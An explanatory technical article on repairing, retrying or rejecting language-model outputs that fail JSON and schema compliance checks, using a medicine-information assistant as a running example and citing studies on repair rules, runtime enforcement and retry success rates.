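# Repairing or rejecting AI outputs that fail a structural compliance check

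## What the checks test and what can happen when an output fails

A structural compliance check automatically tests the form of an AI system's output. It can test whether the text follows the syntax of a data format, includes every required field, keeps each value within permitted limits, or contains a mandatory sentence. Developers run these checks on language models because other programs, as well as people, read the output. When an output fails, the surrounding software can repair it by fixed rules, get another one from the model, or hold it back. The appropriate response depends on what the check tested and how much a repair could alter the output's meaning.

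### From text to data

To let a language model's text control a calendar or a database, a developer asks for it in a format that programs can read, most often JSON, which writes data as named fields with values. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* describes two ways of using it. In function calling, the model writes the name of an operation and the values to run it with, such as a query to a shop's order database, and the developer's program carries it out. In the second, the reply to the user is itself JSON, so that an app can show different parts of it in different places on the screen.

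The first program to process the text is a parser, which turns it into data or rejects it if the syntax is wrong. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,319 arithmetic word problems and a short prompt that asked for JSON. It solved 95.7% of them, but none of its replies parsed because it had put every object inside a Markdown code fence, the pair of lines with three backticks that chat windows use to display code. Gemma 2, a small open model, did the same and solved 88.4% of the problems. Galeone and colleagues count a correct answer that doesn't parse as equal to a wrong one. That is fair when the program using the output stops at the first error, though the same team recovered those answers with a more lenient parser in order to score them.

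Some providers now prevent many such failures with constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the required format. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, developers can get invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types even after careful prompting. Even with constrained decoding, OpenAI notes, the output may not match the format if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit halfway through an object.

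### What a check can test

Take a health assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its developer requires a JSON object with four fields: an answer in plain words, the unit of any dose, a list of sources, and a warning to consult a professional. The unit must be mg, mcg (micrograms) or mL, or null if the answer gives no dose. For a question about paracetamol, a good output looks like this:

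```json
{
  "answer": "The usual adult dose of paracetamol is 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, and no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours.",
  "dose_unit": "mg",
  "sources": ["Patient leaflet for paracetamol"],
  "warning": "This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine."
}
```

A validator, the program that runs the check and reports what failed, first tests syntax, meaning whether the brackets, commas and quotation marks form valid JSON. OpenAI's older "JSON mode" covers only syntax.

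The next check is against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits that an output must satisfy. Schemas are commonly written in JSON Schema. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines them as JSON documents that "describe and constrain other JSON documents". Under the JSON Schema validation specification, an object is valid when every location within it satisfies all the asserted constraints. For the health assistant, the schema requires the four fields, makes `sources` a list of strings, and limits `dose_unit` to its permitted values.

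Some rules relate several fields to each other. For example, the developer might want at least one source whenever the answer gives a dose. Oxygen XML's *JSON Schema Components* describes JSON Schema keywords for such rules. `dependentRequired` makes other fields mandatory when a given field is present, and `if` with `then` or `else` applies a rule only when a condition holds. OpenAI's service requires every field to be present, with null for a missing value, so `dependentRequired` doesn't work for the health assistant's rule, which has to check the value of `dose_unit`. An `if` rule can check that value, but the model provider may not enforce it. Google's *Structured outputs* lists the keywords that its Gemini models support, and conditional ones are not among them. The models ignore unsupported keywords, so the developer has to check the rule in a separate validator after the model has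 finished.

Some outputs must include specific text, such as a warning. A schema can require a `warning` field that holds a string, but an empty string would pass. To check the wording, the developer has to specify the exact text, set a pattern it must match, or write a validator that searches for certain phrases. If the warning belongs in the prose of the answer, the schema has no separate field to test, so the check has to search the answer itself.

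None of the checks so far test whether the content is true. If the paracetamol object had mcg in place of mg throughout, the dose would be a thousand times too small, but the object would still pass because mcg is an allowed unit, all the fields are present, and the warning is in place. An output that passes every check but is wrong or unfit for its purpose is a silent failure.

An output can match its schema and still contain many wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then checked in order whether each reply parsed, matched the schema and contained the correct values. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, passed the schema check 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of the values right. Part of that gap comes from strict marking, which gives no credit for "United States" where the key has "American".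 Partial credit for overlapping words raises the figure to 86.9%, which still leaves considerable error that no schema would catch. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results reflect cheap bulk extraction better than a model's best effort.

Ray (2026) gives a more everyday example in *The Constraint Tax*. A small model was asked to schedule a 30-minute meeting with someone named Leo. It produced a calendar entry with the correct date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would have accepted the entry. Ray points out that retrying after a parsing error does not help with such outputs, because they parse without error.

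### Three failed outputs

Now suppose that the health assistant's model produces three outputs that fail.

One output is the paracetamol object above, unchanged, inside a Markdown code fence. It fails the syntax check, although it contains everything the user needs.

Another has a unit outside the list:

```json
{
  "answer": "The usual adult dose of paracetamol is one or two tablets every four to six hours, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours.",
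  "dose_unit": "tablets",
  "sources": ["Patient leaflet for paracetamol"],
  "warning": "This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine."
}
```

If each tablet contains 500 mg, this is the same advice as before. But the object doesn't include the tablet's strength, so no program can work out the milligrams from it. It is a little uncomfortable that this output fails while the badly wrong one with micrograms passes.

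The last has a correct answer, unit and source, and no warning:

```json
{
  "answer": "The usual adult dose of paracetamol is 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, and no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours.",
  "dose_unit": "mg",
  "sources": ["Patient leaflet for paracetamol"]
}
```

### The possible responses

Guardrails, a Python framework from Guardrails AI for checking a language model's inputs and outputs, has a named action for most of the things software can do when an output fails a check. Developers set the action separately for each validator, so a bad unit and a missing warning can be handled differently. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven actions. Its *Validator OnFail Actions* shows what each action would do with the output "damn you!" when a validator bans the word "damn".

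FIX applies a fixed rule to the output without calling a model, which is deterministic repair. Here the rule deletes the banned word, so "damn you!" becomes "you!". REASK discards the output and asks the model for a new one, with the validator's error message in the prompt, which is regeneration. FIX_REASK applies the rule first, runs the validator again, and asks the model for a new output only if the repaired text still fails. FILTER drops the field that failed and returns the rest of the object. REFRAIN returns nothing. EXCEPTION raises an error for the developer's code to handle. NOOP, for "no operation", logs the failure and returns "damn you!" unchanged.

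Rejection here means refusing to use a failed output. REASK and REFRAIN both count as rejection, and so does EXCEPTION unless the developer's code uses the text anyway.

NOOP is also the default, according to a comment in a code sample in Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*. If a developer installs a validator without setting anything else, Guardrails logs the failure and the user still receives the failed output.

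The FIX action does not always produce a usable output. Some validators have no repair rule, and where one is missing or unsuitable, Guardrails AI lets developers supply their own function, so the repair depends on what they wrote. A fixed output can also pass the check and still be poor, as with "You!", which contains no banned word but is barely a sentence. Regeneration can likewise produce an output that passes but doesn't help the user. In one of Guardrails AI's own examples, the user asks for a made-up person and email address while a validator forbids personal information. After one REASK, the result has placeholder tags where the name and address should be.

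For the health assistant, the actions that treat the three failures differently would work out like this:

| Action | Object in a code fence | Unit is "tablets" | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIX | Strip the fence and leave the object alone | Substitute a listed unit, if someone has written a rule for choosing it | Insert a stock warning |
| REASK | Ask again and report that the text did not parse | Ask again and name the permitted units | Ask again and name the missing field |
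| FIX_REASK | Strip the fence, recheck, and ask again only if the object still fails | Substitute, recheck, and ask again only if the unit still fails | Insert, recheck, and ask again only if the warning still fails |
| FILTER | No effect: until the text parses there are no fields to drop | Return the answer, sources and warning without a unit | No effect: the field is already absent |
| NOOP | Log it; the next program cannot read the text | Log it; the app receives a unit it does not know | Log it; the user reads a dose with no warning |

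In every column, REFRAIN returns nothing and EXCEPTION raises an error. The code-fence column does not quite fit the scheme, because validators for single fields need a parsed object to work on. When a model returns the wrong structure altogether, Guardrails AI automatically retries the call, with growing pauses, until the wait between requests reaches 60 seconds. Instructor's *JSON extraction* describes a different first step. If the text does not parse as it stands, Instructor, a library for getting structured data out of models, looks for a code block and takes the contents.

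When software appends a stock warning to an output the model has already written, the output satisfies the validator at once, but the warning may not help the person reading about paracetamol. This concern doesn't arise with fences. Of Guardrails' seven actions, only NOOP and EXCEPTION work with streaming, in which the user sees the text while the model is still writing it, so an assistant that streams its answers cannot use FIX to add the warning.

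Guardrails AI recommends REASK and FIX for simple uses and advises developers to switch to exceptions as their uses grow more complex. It argues that exceptions are more flexible, but gives no measurements. The argument seems right, because settings on single validators allow different policies for units and warnings but handle combinations of failures badly. For example, a developer may be willing to insert a missing warning into an otherwise sound output, but not to repair an output that lacks a warning and also has "tablets" as its unit. Code that catches an exception can check which validators failed together and choose how to respond.

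None of Guardrails' seven actions sends a failed output to a person, so the developer has to build that path behind EXCEPTION or in a custom function. Flowable's *Guardrails*, the manual for a business-process product, describes something closer. When an output fails, the developer can have Flowable raise a business error, log a warning and continue, or reject the output. An error can route the case to a review task. A rejection discards the output and records the reason, and the surrounding process can then retry with a different prompt, return a fallback message or escalate to a human. Flowable has no counterpart to FIX for outputs, because its guardrails can rewrite only the model's input. It also stops at the first violation in a developer's list of guardrails, so an output with a bad unit and a missing warning could reach the reviewer with only one of the two faults recorded.

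## Repair by fixed rules

Deterministic repair takes little compute, and the same output always gets the same repair. But a rule operates only on the text and can't take the intended meaning into account. Some rules only remove extra text around the answer, while others delete part of the answer or add content the model never wrote. The repairs below are ordered roughly from safest to riskiest.

### Removing a code fence

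The first of the health assistant's failed outputs was a sound JSON object inside a Markdown code fence. Shortened to one field, the repair turns this

````text
```json
{"dose_unit": "mg"}
```
````

into this:

```json
{"dose_unit": "mg"}
```

One substitution deletes the three backticks and the language name at the start, and another deletes the three backticks at the end. The content between them stays the same. The object then passes the check if it has no other fault.

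The output often does have another fault. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in a program that answers questions in three steps: it identifies the people, places and organisations in a question, gathers facts about them, and writes an answer. Each step had its own schema. The prompt included the schema and an instruction not to use code fences. When an output failed, the program sent the validator's error back to the model and asked again, up to three times. Of the models' 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

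Fences caused 681 of the failures. When Verma removed them and ran the validator again, only 327 outputs, or 48.0%, passed. Of the other 354, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had an identifier in the wrong pattern, and one lacked a field. Verma did not test whether the content of any output was correct, so the 48.0% measures only schema compliance.

The 48% figure depends heavily on one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 640 of the fenced outputs, and 45.3% of them passed once the fence was removed. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 41, and 90.2% of those passed. None of the other seven models began an output with a fence. Because 48% isn't a general success rate for fence removal, the rate needs measuring for each model and schema.

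A code fence also makes the error message less informative. The parser stops at the first backtick, so the validator reports only invalid JSON, without any errors in the object inside. In the study, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages mentioned only a parse error, even though the output also violated the schema once the fence was removed.

Haiku used up attempts this way. All 475 of its first attempts had fences. After the error message, 240 of the second attempts passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no attempt had a fence, and every failure was a broken length limit. The model ran out of attempts in 24 cases. In all 24, the first attempt had already broken the length limit on the field that failed at the end, but in 23 of them the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out.

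Verma therefore suggests stripping the fence first and basing the retry message on the remaining errors. There seems to be no reason not to, although Verma did not test whether models would then fix the length sooner.

Hidden faults can also mislead a developer who is comparing prompts. In a small trial with Haiku, Verma counted all length failures, including those underneath fences, and found similar rates for a prompt with examples of right and wrong formatting (36.9%) and the standard prompt (37.8%). When the hidden failures were left out, the prompt with examples appeared to have more length failures (22.7% against 14.4%). Outputs from the prompt with examples had fewer fences (25.0% of attempts against 49.0%), so fewer of their length failures were hidden.

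### Fixing quotes and commas

Models sometimes write JSON with small syntax errors, and free libraries exist to correct them. AI SDK's *Repair Malformed JSON with jsonrepair*, a recipe from a toolkit for building AI applications, recommends running the model's text through one such library, then parsing the result, then validating it against the schema. Applied to the health assistant, the repairs it lists would look like this:

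| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single quotes | `{'dose_unit': 'mg'}` | `{"dose_unit": "mg"}` |
| No quotes around a field name | `{dose_unit: "mg"}` | `{"dose_unit": "mg"}` |
| Comma after the last item | `{"sources": ["Patient leaflet",]}` | `{"sources": ["Patient leaflet"]}` |

These repairs preserve the content because each broken text has only one sensible reading. Longer strings can have more than one. In `{'answer': 'Don't take more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours.'}`, the apostrophe in "Don't" is the same character as the closing quote, so a repair program may treat it as the end of the answer and cut off everything after "Don".

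The library can also handle comments, which JSON does not allow. This repair is riskier than its place on the list suggests. If a model writes `{"dose": 500} // adults only`, the only way to get valid JSON without adding a field is to delete the comment, but the comment restricts the dose to adults.

### Closing a truncated list

When a model reaches its length limit, its output stops, often with brackets still open. The same library adds the missing closing brackets. If only the last bracket was missing, the repaired output is complete.

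Now suppose that the health assistant also answers questions about which medicines interact with each other, and that its output stops partway through a list:

```text
{"medicine": "ibuprofen", "interacts_with": ["aspirin", "naproxen",
```

The repair removes the last comma and closes the list and the object:

```json
{"medicine": "ibuprofen", "interacts_with": ["aspirin", "naproxen"]}
```

The repaired output parses, both fields are present, and both entries are true. But the model would have listed warfarin next, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. A user who takes warfarin sees a list that looks complete but omits it. The repair created this silent failure, because without the added brackets the parser would have rejected the output and nobody would have read it.

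Experiments on other kinds of files show the same gap between a valid result and a complete one. In *REPAIRFORMER*, Paul, King and Shokri (2026) trained a model to repair damaged files. They collected valid files from GitHub, damaged them, and compared each repaired file with the original. For short programs in a small version of the C language, the model made 97.5% of the programs valid again when the damage was a single character, and the repaired files kept 95.2% of the original text. When the ending was missing, it made 99.0% of the programs valid, but the repaired files kept only 76.8% of the original text. RepairFormer can at least guess at what is missing, which a rule that closes brackets cannot do.

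Model providers usually report why a model stopped, and software should check that reason before trying to repair the output. In one attempt in Verma's study, Claude Sonnet 5 returned an empty output after using exactly 4,096 tokens, the limit Verma had set. The program had not recorded the stop reason, so Verma could establish only that the record was consistent with the model running out of tokens.

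The order of the fields can also help catch truncated output. Verma's schema for gathering facts puts the list of facts first, then a required count of them. If a model writes the fields in that order and stops partway through the list, closing the brackets leaves an object with no count, which fails the check.

Another repair can undo this protection. The health assistant's schema puts the required `warning` field last, so an output that stops in the middle of its sources has no warning and fails the check. But if the software closes the brackets and inserts a stock warning, the truncated output passes. Someone reviewing either rule alone could easily approve it.

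AI SDK advises developers to raise the token limit or simplify the schema when responses are "severely truncated". The warfarin example suggests a stricter rule, since a list missing one item can do as much harm as one missing ten. If the provider reports that the model hit its token limit, the software should reject the output, even if adding the missing brackets would make it parse.

### Converting types

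A model may write a number as text, as in `{"max_tablets": "8"}`, where the schema requires `{"max_tablets": 8}`. Converting it preserves the content.

Developers often get this repair without asking for it. Pydantic, the Python library Verma used as a validator, converts types by default. Verma found no type errors among the failures, but the models may still have produced wrong types, because Pydantic would have converted many of them without reporting a failure.

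Some conversions lose content. If a rule turns the batch number "007" into a number, the zeros disappear. A rule can also misread "1.000", which is one thousand in German notation and one in English. A simple precaution is to convert the value back and compare it with the original. "8" passes this check, but "007" comes back as "7", so the software should not convert it.

### Deleting an invalid field

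Paul and colleagues give an example in which a colon is missing:

```text
{"id": 17, "status" "active"}
```

A program that repairs by deletion can return this:

```json
{"id": 17}
```

The result is valid JSON, and it also passes the schema check if the schema makes `status` optional. But the status is missing, and inserting a colon would have preserved it.

Paul and colleagues compared their model, RepairFormer, with DDMax, a program that finds the largest part of a file that the parser accepts and deletes the rest. On a benchmark built by an earlier team, DDMax made 98% of the files valid, and its repaired files kept 81% of the original text. RepairFormer made 88% valid and kept 94%. A third program, εREPAIR, searches for a repair using insertions, replacements and deletions. It made 97% valid and kept 92%, the best combined result on that benchmark, so a high repair rate does not require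 deleting much of the content. But εREPAIR was slower. On Paul and colleagues' own benchmark, it took an average of 48.6 seconds per file, compared with 9.7 for RepairFormer.

These percentages are weak evidence about language models' outputs, because the files were ordinary data and program files with artificial damage. They also measure content by counting changed characters. Changing "mg" to "mcg" in the paracetamol object adds one character and would leave the score above 99%, although the dose would be badly wrong.

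For the output with "tablets" as its unit, deletion removes `dose_unit` and returns the rest. A person can still read "one or two tablets" in the answer, so an app that only displays the text loses little. An app that calculates a daily total loses the unit it needs, but it can detect that the field is missing.

Validators can also delete content without raising an error. By default, Pydantic ignores any field that the schema does not define. If the health assistant's model adds a field saying that the dose is for adults only, the output passes validation and the user never sees that warning.

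### Replacing a value

A rule can also swap the invalid unit for a permitted one:

| | `answer` | `dose_unit` |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "...one or two tablets every four to six hours..." | `"tablets"` |
| After | "...one or two tablets every four to six hours..." | `"mg"` |

The repair adds a claim that was not in the original output. A program that reads the number from the answer and the unit from its field will record a dose of one or two milligrams, which is far too little to have any effect. This is worse than deleting the field, because the app cannot detect that anything is missing.

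Replacing a value is safe when the new value means the same thing. A rule that changes "milligrams" or "MG" to "mg" preserves the content, provided that someone who knows the subject wrote the list of equivalents. "Tablets" cannot go on that list because the number of milligrams varies by tablet.

Verma describes a harder case, in which the schema required every identifier to start with a lower-case letter. One of the GPT-5.6 models wrote `888_7th_avenue` for a building whose name is a street address. The identifier `building_888_7th_avenue` would pass, but the task gives a repair program no instruction to add that prefix. A cruder rule that deletes everything before the first letter would turn both `888_7th_avenue` and `350_5th_avenue` into `th_avenue`. Later steps in Verma's program refer to entities by their identifiers, so facts about the two buildings would end up under one name.

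Cutting a text to fit a length limit is replacement too. The answer about paracetamol has 118 characters. With a limit of 80, cutting it leaves this:

```text
The usual adult dose of paracetamol is 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours,
```

The part that is gone is the daily maximum.

Sometimes it is better to change the schema than the output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke Verma's length limits 18 times, mostly by a little. Eight notes, for example, had between 251 and 315 characters when the limit was 250. Verma then validated the same outputs against a schema with higher limits, and all 18 length failures disappeared. A limit may exist for a good reason, such as the width of a database column, but if nobody knows the reason, it makes little sense to cut sentences to meet the limit.

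### Inserting a missing value

Suppose the model gives a dose but leaves out the unit field:

```json
{
  "answer": "The usual adult dose of paracetamol is 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, and no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours.",
  "sources": ["Patient leaflet for paracetamol"],
  "warning": "This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine."
}
```

A common rule fills any gap with an empty value, here `"dose_unit": null`, so that the output passes the check. But in this schema null means that the answer gives no dose, so the repair adds a false claim. An empty list of sources is also misleading when the model did use a leaflet, because readers will think the answer has no source.

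A missing warning is different because the developer knows the required wording in advance, so the software can insert the exact text. This does not ensure that the warning helps the reader.

### Stopping a program or editing what it does

Computer security researchers have studied the similar question of whether a monitor should stop or correct a program that is about to break a rule. Their work provides two tests for repair rules.

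Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can only stop a program. The paper's security automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps allowed in each. One example prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows both actions. Once the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state that forbids sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

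Schneider proved that monitors limited to stopping the text can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever comes next. "The output never contains a banned word" is a safety property, but "the output contains a warning" is not, because a text without a warning may still get one in its next sentence. If the monitor stops the text early, it may block an output that was about to comply, and if it lets the text run, the text may end without a warning.

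Schneider also considered notifying the program of its error so that it could try a different step, which is similar to prompting a model to regenerate an output. Schneider kept termination as the basic response because under some policies the program has no acceptable way to continue.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gave monitors more powers. A suppression automaton can remove individual steps and let the program carry on. An insertion automaton can add steps, and an edit automaton can do both. In one example, the policy requires a program to use a resource at least once between acquiring and releasing it. If the program tries to release the resource without having used it, an insertion automaton adds a use first. Software that adds a missing warning just before the end of an output works the same way.

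Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, a monitor that can edit a program's steps can't enforce any more rules than one that can only stop the program. The conditions are that the program may produce any sequence of steps, and that the monitor must pass on each step of a valid sequence before it looks at the next. Editing helps only if the monitor has some information about what the program will do, or if it may treat different sequences as equivalent, for example by holding back steps and releasing them later. This limit matters for assistants that show text while the model is still writing, because the monitor can't take back a sentence the reader has already been shown.

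### Four tests for a repair

According to Ligatti and colleagues, an enforcement mechanism should satisfy two principles. Soundness means that everything that comes out obeys the policy. Transparency means that anything that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning. For a repair rule R that takes an output x and returns R(x), this gives two tests:

1. R(x) passes the check. If the rule cannot achieve that, the software rejects the output.
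2. If x already passes, R(x) = x.

AI SDK's sample code runs its repair library on every output, even valid ones, so it relies on the library to satisfy the second test. Parsing first, and repairing only if parsing fails, removes that dependence.

A third test is to run the repair twice. The second run should change nothing, so R(R(x)) = R(x). A complete repair that passes the first two tests will also pass this one, because R(x) passes the compliance check and the repair leaves passing outputs alone. The third test is still useful because it is easy to automate and needs no record of the correct output. It also catches faults in single rules within a longer repair. For example, a rule might add a warning to the end of the answer but check for an existing one only in the `warning` field, so each run would add another copy.

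A bad repair rule can satisfy all three properties. For example, a rule could replace every failed output with the same stock object, such as advice on paracetamol, whatever the user asked. The stock object passes the check, valid outputs stay as they are, and a second run changes nothing. Transparency does not exclude this rule because it protects only outputs that were already valid.

Taleb, Hallé and Khoury point out in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces* that the original theoretical definition of enforcement lets a monitor replace an invalid sequence with any valid one, even an unrelated one. In their example, a policy requires a program to close every file it opens, and the program fails to close the last one. The monitor could add the missing step, but it could also comply in absurd ways, such as deleting the record of all the files the program had handled correctly.

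Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found that two automata from the same published theory enforced the same policy but handled an invalid sequence differently. Ligatti and colleagues had illustrated their work with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. Bielova and Massacci compared the automaton drawn for that example with the one built by following the same team's general proof. The two gave equivalent results on valid sequences. But when a customer took one apple, browsed without paying, and then paid for two apples and took them, the drawn automaton issued a warning and allowed the two-apple purchase, while the one built from the proof output nothing.

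So a repair needs a fourth test: it must preserve the content. Taleb and colleagues offer a way to include this test. Their monitor generates every change it is allowed to make, discards the results that break the policy, and ranks the rest by a separate standard that the developer supplies. For the health assistant's output with "tablets", the candidates would be mg, mcg, mL and null. All four pass the schema, and nothing in the output gives a reason to prefer one of them, so the software should reject it. The fenced object has one obvious candidate. Repairing only when there is one plausible candidate seems a good general rule, although it works only if the developer has thought of all the plausible candidates.

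*ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) describes a working system for solving planning problems stated in ordinary language, such as a nurse rota with both strict rules and personal preferences. A language model writes the problem as a JSON object, and ordinary code turns that object into a program that finds the best solution. If the JSON is malformed, fixed rules use the schema to move misplaced closing brackets and remove the labels that JSON does not allow on list items. The software accepts the repaired object only if its structure is right and it still contains the original strings and numbers.

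To see how much the repair contributed, Goel and colleagues switched it off for a sample of 100 problems. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points, or two problems, on the 45 that included preferences. It did not change on the 55 that had only strict requirements. From this small benefit, they infer that syntax errors were uncommon. Accuracy here means that the final solution reached the known best value, whereas Verma measured only whether outputs passed checks. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a cautious repair can recover right answers.

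Checking that the original strings and numbers are still present after a repair would also catch several of the bad repairs above, such as deleting `"active"`, changing "tablets" to "mg", or cutting the daily maximum from an answer. The check has to allow intended conversions, such as "8" to 8. It also needs to be paired with a check for additions, because inserting a null leaves every original string in place. It does not catch values that end up in the wrong position. If a repair swapped a single dose with a daily maximum, both numbers would still be present.

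The truncated list of medicines passes all four tests. The repaired list matches the schema, the rule leaves complete lists alone, a second run changes nothing, and both medicines that the model named are still present. The last test misses the omission of warfarin because it compares the repaired output with what the model wrote, and the model never wrote "warfarin". Detecting the omission requires information from outside the list, such as the provider's stop reason or the expected number of items.

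## Discarding the output and generating another

No fixed rule can turn "tablets" into milligrams, because the health assistant's output doesn't give the strength of a tablet. A second call to the model might produce the dose in milligrams. But the call costs money and takes time, and the new output can contain new mistakes.

The software can call the model again in two ways. In a fresh draw, it resends the original prompt and relies on the model's random choice of tokens to produce a different output. In an informed retry, it adds information about the failure, as Guardrails' REASK does with the validator's error message. Spring AI's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction*, part of the manual for a Java toolkit, describes the same method. Other systems also include the failed output.

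### How many draws it takes

If each output independently passes the check with probability p, then k outputs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each draw passes with probability p, the expected number of draws until one passes is 1/p. To see why, call that number N. The software always makes one draw, and if that draw fails, which has probability 1 − p, it needs another N draws on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If the software makes at most k draws, the expected number is lower, (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p.

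If 89% of outputs pass the check, the software must generate 1.12 outputs on average to get one that passes, and four outputs in a row fail about once in 6,800 cases.

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, gave 320 written clinical scenarios to each of three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to return treatment decisions in a fixed format, with units and dose frequencies chosen from set lists. The first-attempt pass rate was almost exactly 89%. When an output failed, Shen's program sent the model the scenario, the failed output, the errors and the schema, and asked up to three times for a correction.

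| | Passed at this step | Still failing | Still failing if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 854 | 106 | 106 |
| First retry | 77 | 29 | 11.7 |
| Second retry | 19 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Third retry | 0 | 10 | 0.14 |

Compliance rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. The three models needed 1.11, 1.20 and 1.14 calls per scenario, close to the formula's 1.12. But ten failures remained, far more than the 0.14 expected from the formula. A developer who monitors only the average number of calls would miss this, because most scenarios pass on the first call and those that keep failing barely affect the average.

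One reason for the gap is that Shen's retries were not fresh draws, since each prompt included the previous errors. Shen also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model always picked the most likely token. Running the same prompt again would then normally return the same failed text, so a retry has a chance only if the prompt changes. Developers can't always choose this setting. In Verma's study of code fences and length limits, the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all rejected it.

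Some failures are also systematic. Suppose that 1% of scenarios can never pass and the other 99% pass 89.9% of the time. The overall pass rate is still 89.0%, but after four draws about 9.7 of 960 outputs fail, nearly all from the 1% that can never pass. That is close to Shen's ten, but the match is partly luck, because only 73% of the first retries passed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For a single item, the chance that every draw fails shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. The average of that chance over many items can shrink far more slowly, because after enough draws only the items with tiny pass rates are left. For example, if pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of items still failing after k draws is 1/(k + 1). After four draws that is one item in five, whereas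 applying the average pass rate of one half to every item would give one in sixteen.

Repeated outputs from a current model can be very similar. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 500 logic problems into a formal language three times each. About 23% of the translations gave a wrong answer, but the three attempts disagreed on only seven problems.

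### Retries on real schemas

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) compared retries with constrained decoding on 9,558 JSON schemas from real software. The study measured coverage, the share of schemas for which a model produced a valid output, and allowed up to five retries.

| | Constrained decoding | Fresh draws | Informed retries |
|---|---|---|---|
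| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% in 1.7 s | 86%, rising to 94%, in 4.1 s | 86%, rising to 94%, in 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% in 1.9 s | 91%, rising to 97%, in 3.2 s | 91%, rising to 98%, in 3.1 s |

The abstract of *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports 95% coverage with validator feedback, which adds one to three seconds per schema, and coverage as low as 50% for popular constrained decoders. Retries account for only part of that gap. GPT-5 nano produced a valid output for 86% of the schemas on its first attempt without any constraint, and the constrained decoders did badly largely because they could not handle many of the schemas.

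The formula fails here too, even when each output is generated from scratch. Six attempts left 6% of schemas without a valid output. If the attempts were independent, a 14% failure rate on the first attempt would have left fewer than one schema in 100,000 without one.

Error messages made little difference on simple schemas. On the two hardest groups of schemas from GitHub, they raised coverage by about 4 to 6 percentage points compared with generating another output without them. The study weights all schemas equally, regardless of how often people use them, and doesn't test whether the values in a valid output are correct.

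### What to tell the model

Including the failed output in the prompt can make retries less successful. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) gave small coding models 378 programming tasks and up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks when each retry started fresh, but 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program, whether or not the test results were also included. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

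Yuvraj Verma argues that generating a new program works better than repairing a failed one because a model that sees the failed program anchors on it. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries nearly reproduced it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of language models on interactive search tasks, also found that retrying without telling the model about the error worked better than showing it an error message, because models often repeated an invalid query when the prompt pointed it out.

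Larger models seem to make better use of their errors. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared five fresh draws with up to five attempts in which each retry included the failed program and its error. Fresh draws solved more tasks with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), while retries solved more with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%). Retries also used fewer tokens, but they stopped at the first success, while the fresh draws ran five times on every task. The two methods also used different temperatures.

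A developer can also retry with a description of the error but without the failed output. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested this on 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm. Within five retries, simply generating new programs recovered 68.3% of the failures. Adding short instructions chosen for the type of error, without the failed program, recovered 85.3%. Asking the model to edit the failed program recovered only 21.4%, although that prompt also worded the task differently.

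The instructions worked just as well when Aphale and Singh took them from a different failure on the same task (86.1%). So the models seem to have needed general advice about the task more than a diagnosis, and a developer can put such advice in the first prompt. Doing so raised first-attempt success on 700 new scenes from 19.3% to 36.9%. But unsuitable advice did harm. On a task where the robot had to grip a nut by its rim, an instruction to grip objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

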